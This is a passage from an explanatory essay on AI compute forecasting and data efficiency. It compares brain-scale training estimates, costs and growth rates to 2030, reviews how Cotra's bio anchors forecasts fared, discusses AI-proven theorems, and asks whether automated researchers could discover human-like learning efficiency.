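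The memory requirement is harder to estimate. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores less than 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit on the card. A reader then pointed out that Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the card holds, but kept the overall estimate.

Training such a system could also take little compute. Raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For AI models, by one estimate, the same ratio is several hundred million. If the human ratio applied, training would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 20 years, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, and a thousand of these cards could do it in about a week.

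All of this depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. Byrnes's biggest doubt is that researchers may miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force, which could raise the compute requirement by several orders of magnitude. Byrnes and Cotra disagree less than it appears from their numbers, because Cotra estimated the compute needed with the methods of 2020, while Byrnes estimated the compute needed once somebody has a much better algorithm.

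### What would a brain-sized model cost to train?

If a synapse counts as one parameter and a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) depends only on the amount of data. The table shows the compute for three amounts of data, along with the loss that the corrected Chinchilla law predicts for each. The same law predicts a loss of 2.0 for GPT-3.

| Training data | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Predicted loss |
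|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the language a person takes in by adulthood | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.4 times | 3.7 |
| One pass over a person's sensory experience, by Patel's estimate | 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 190 times | 2.0 |
| Compute-optimal training, at 20 tokens per parameter | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 3.8 million times | 1.83 |

The predicted losses treat all the data as text, which is a questionable assumption for sensory experience, but they give a rough estimate of what ordinary training would achieve. The enormous network would need 10¹¹ tokens just to match GPT-3, using 190 times the compute. With compute-optimal training, it would come within 0.012 of the floor, close enough to pass the direct approach's test with a paper of average length.

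Only the compute-optimal case implies that human-level intelligence would take much more compute. A model trained that way would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, as much language as a person would encounter in 10 million lifetimes, so it would be about as far from human data efficiency as any model ever built. A brain-sized network that learned as efficiently as a person would need so little data that training it would take little compute, despite its size. The compute-optimal case therefore doesn't support the claim that achieving human-level intelligence and human data efficiency together requires a huge increase in compute.

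Even if the extra compute went into studying the same data more thoroughly, a brain-sized network would have to go through one person's lifetime of language about 8 million times to reach 10³⁰ FLOP. A thousand passes would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of five models for about 16 passes each, and doing the same with brain-sized networks would take 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest companies could reach both totals today. Both would rise tenfold if each synapse were worth ten parameters.

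The search for a new learning algorithm could also use a lot of compute, since it might take many failed runs at full size. This is a more plausible reason to expect a large total, but that compute would go to research, and we could infer little from it about how much the resulting system needs.

Carlsmith's estimate suggests that the sensory case is too high for a system that works like a brain. Spread over 18 years of waking life, 10¹¹ tokens is about 260 a second. Using every parameter on each token would take 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 160 times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. On average, a synapse carries at most one signal a second, so most of a brain's connections are idle at any moment.

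### What could companies afford by 2030?

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, though its largest may have taken more. The table shows roughly what larger training runs would require. It uses Epoch AI's 2023 figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and assumes a run of 100 days on chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and draw one kilowatt, including cooling.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2023 prices | Chips | Power |
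|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $250 million | 12,000 | 12 megawatts |
| 10²⁸ | $25 billion | 1.2 million | 1.2 gigawatts |
| 10³⁰ | $2.5 trillion | 120 million | 120 gigawatts |
| 10³² | $250 trillion | 12 billion | 12,000 gigawatts |

A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP looks like a very large industrial project, and one of 10³⁰ would need the output of more than a hundred reactors. A run of 10³² would cost about twice what the world produces in a year. But prices should fall. Cotra assumed that the cost of computing would halve every two and a half years, which would cut the 2030 price of a 10³⁰ run to about $360 billion. She also assumed that no developer would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's annual output on one model, or about $300 billion for the United States today. A brain-sized, compute-optimal model would cost slightly more than that.

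Growth rates give a lower figure. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses Epoch AI data in which the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would take a run from 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Available hardware may be growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. An earlier Epoch AI finding, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, was that capacity doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold a year. Four years of 2.6-fold annual growth from the same starting point would give only about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

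Chips also have to exchange data while they work. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, so adding chips becomes much less effective. Money, growth rates and engineering all suggest that the largest runs of 2030 will use around 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 100 times today's level but still about 100 times less than the compute-optimal brain would need.

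Better algorithms could close that remaining gap. Epoch AI estimates that they have recently made training three times as efficient each year. If that continues, a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030 would achieve as much as a run of 10³⁰ FLOP using 2026 methods. Some of these gains come from changes that work better at larger scale, and nobody knows how long the gains will last.

### How have the forecasts held up?

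Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. She based her estimate largely on one study, which found that the compute needed to match an old image classifier had halved every 16 months. She then assumed that progress would be slower on harder problems. Later research found faster progress on harder problems, where more improvements remain to be discovered. Cotra acknowledged in her report that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

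Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the quality of algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, and over six years that error compounds to a difference of nearly 700 times. A later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, had forecast human-level AI for 2043. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into that version, the date moved to 2030.

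According to Astral Codex Ten, the choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the one for a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days gives almost the same date as using them all. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this may have been luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that an entirely new approach would make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has arrived, but his conclusion that 2050 was too late still looks right.

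Cotra's recent forecasts have also been too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already manage tasks of about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. In March, Cotra raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

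That progress is relevant to the horizon problem. If a model could learn year-long work only from year-long examples, the higher anchors would apply. Cotra now suspects that most long projects are collections of shorter ones, much as a test with 100 sums is 100 half-minute tasks. A model that can handle two weeks of work might keep a far larger project going by dividing it up and keeping good records. She offered one possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough.

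### How did inefficient learners prove famous theorems?

Eight months later, AI systems were making breakthroughs of that kind. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both have versions for larger tables, and computers can find determinants quickly. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute permanents quickly, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this, for now, the field's most important result of the year. In the same month, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture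 from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

Mathematicians had tried and failed for decades to prove either result, so these systems exceeded human ability in at least one demanding field. But they learned less efficiently than people do, having read far more than any mathematician could.

This is possible partly because a company can spread the cost of training over every copy of a model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would train such a person, because they could still work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model once and then run it in billions of sessions. If a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP serves a billion sessions, each session's share is 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a brain performs in 100 seconds by Carlsmith's central estimate.

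A model can also generate its own practice material in mathematics. The program Lean checks proofs written for it, so no human teacher is needed. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of turning compute into data, because the model trains on its own correct attempts. A program can supply unlimited new problems by varying old ones.

The model still has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce none. An ability can therefore seem to improve suddenly once the model succeeds just often enough to learn from its correct answers.

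Checking helps even after training. A team of AI agents working on a conjecture can try thousands of bad ideas, as long as it recognises the good one. Similarly, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) found that models could complete very large programming jobs when the results were easy to check.

Cotra's scores for her January predictions fit this explanation. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations by August. Several systems had earned perfect marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs. Progress in organising events was only as fast as she had expected. She found no clear case of an AI agent planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding with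 100 guests was still far beyond them. Planning a wedding doesn't take exceptional intelligence, but nobody can try it a thousand times and keep the best attempt.

### Where does data efficiency still matter?

Data efficiency matters most when practice is hard to repeat or the results take a long time to appear. A robot that drops a glass has to wait for someone to clear up before it can try again. A doctor may see a rare disease twice in a career, and a government can't go back and try a different economic policy to compare the results. Simulation helps only if someone understands the problem well enough to simulate it accurately.

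Ordinary jobs contain many problems of this kind. Patel expects AI companies to do well on common tasks, because they can collect examples and train on them in advance. But workers also deal with situations that no training set covers, such as an unusual client or a fault in a system that only one company uses. Patel considers programming such a job, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

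A new employee who takes in 2,000 words an hour encounters about 2 million words in six months of full-time work, and most people are useful by then. Two million words is a tiny amount of text for pretraining, and much of it exists at only one company, so no developer could have included it in advance. Models can use some of it through their input or notes, which is how they improved at Epoch AI's board game. It isn't clear that notes can replace six months of accumulated judgement. Byrnes similarly thinks people's main remaining advantage is working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do.

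This advantage may be smaller than it looks when measured in compute instead of experience. Cotra considers compute the fairest measure for games. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, close to the time a ten-year-old might need. By Carlsmith's estimate, a child's brain does 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 50 hours. Cotra puts a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so Fable would have had to process 450 million tokens to use as much. On this measure, the model used less compute than the child to learn the game. But the comparison leaves out what both had learned earlier, and Fable's training data probably included guides to the game, which came out in 2004.

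Compute often matters most to an employer because it determines the cost. But more compute doesn't help when there is no more data to learn from. If only 20 patients have ever had a disease, a learner that needs 2,000 cases will fail, however cheap its compute is.

### Could inefficient learners discover efficient learning?

According to Patel, AI companies plan to handle these harder jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. The plan works only if systems that lack humans' data efficiency can discover how to achieve it, and Patel leaves open whether they can.

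There is a good case that AI systems could find a way to learn as efficiently as humans do. AI already does well at problems like this one, where a program can score the answer. An AI system can train a small model on 100 million words, measure its loss on text it hasn't seen, and try again. Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five models took 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $300 at Epoch AI's 2023 prices, and the compute for one leading model would be enough for more than 700,000 such attempts. A solution probably exists and may be short, since the human genome is small. The AI system doesn't need to be an efficient learner itself to find it, just as evolution wasn't one when it produced the brain.

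Automated researchers could raise the score without getting closer to human learning, though. Some BabyLM models, for example, matched a far larger model on a grammar test but still couldn't follow instructions. A good method might also show little benefit at small scale, as the transformer could have in a search limited to the smallest models. A method like Branwen's catapulting would be even harder to find, because it might seem to fail for most of a full-size run.

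The search may then depend on judgement about which failures deserve more compute. There is little data to learn this from, because only a handful of ideas have changed the field as much as the transformer did. In March 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of the year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She listed research judgement and creativity among the obstacles, as AI systems still seemed worse at both than human researchers.
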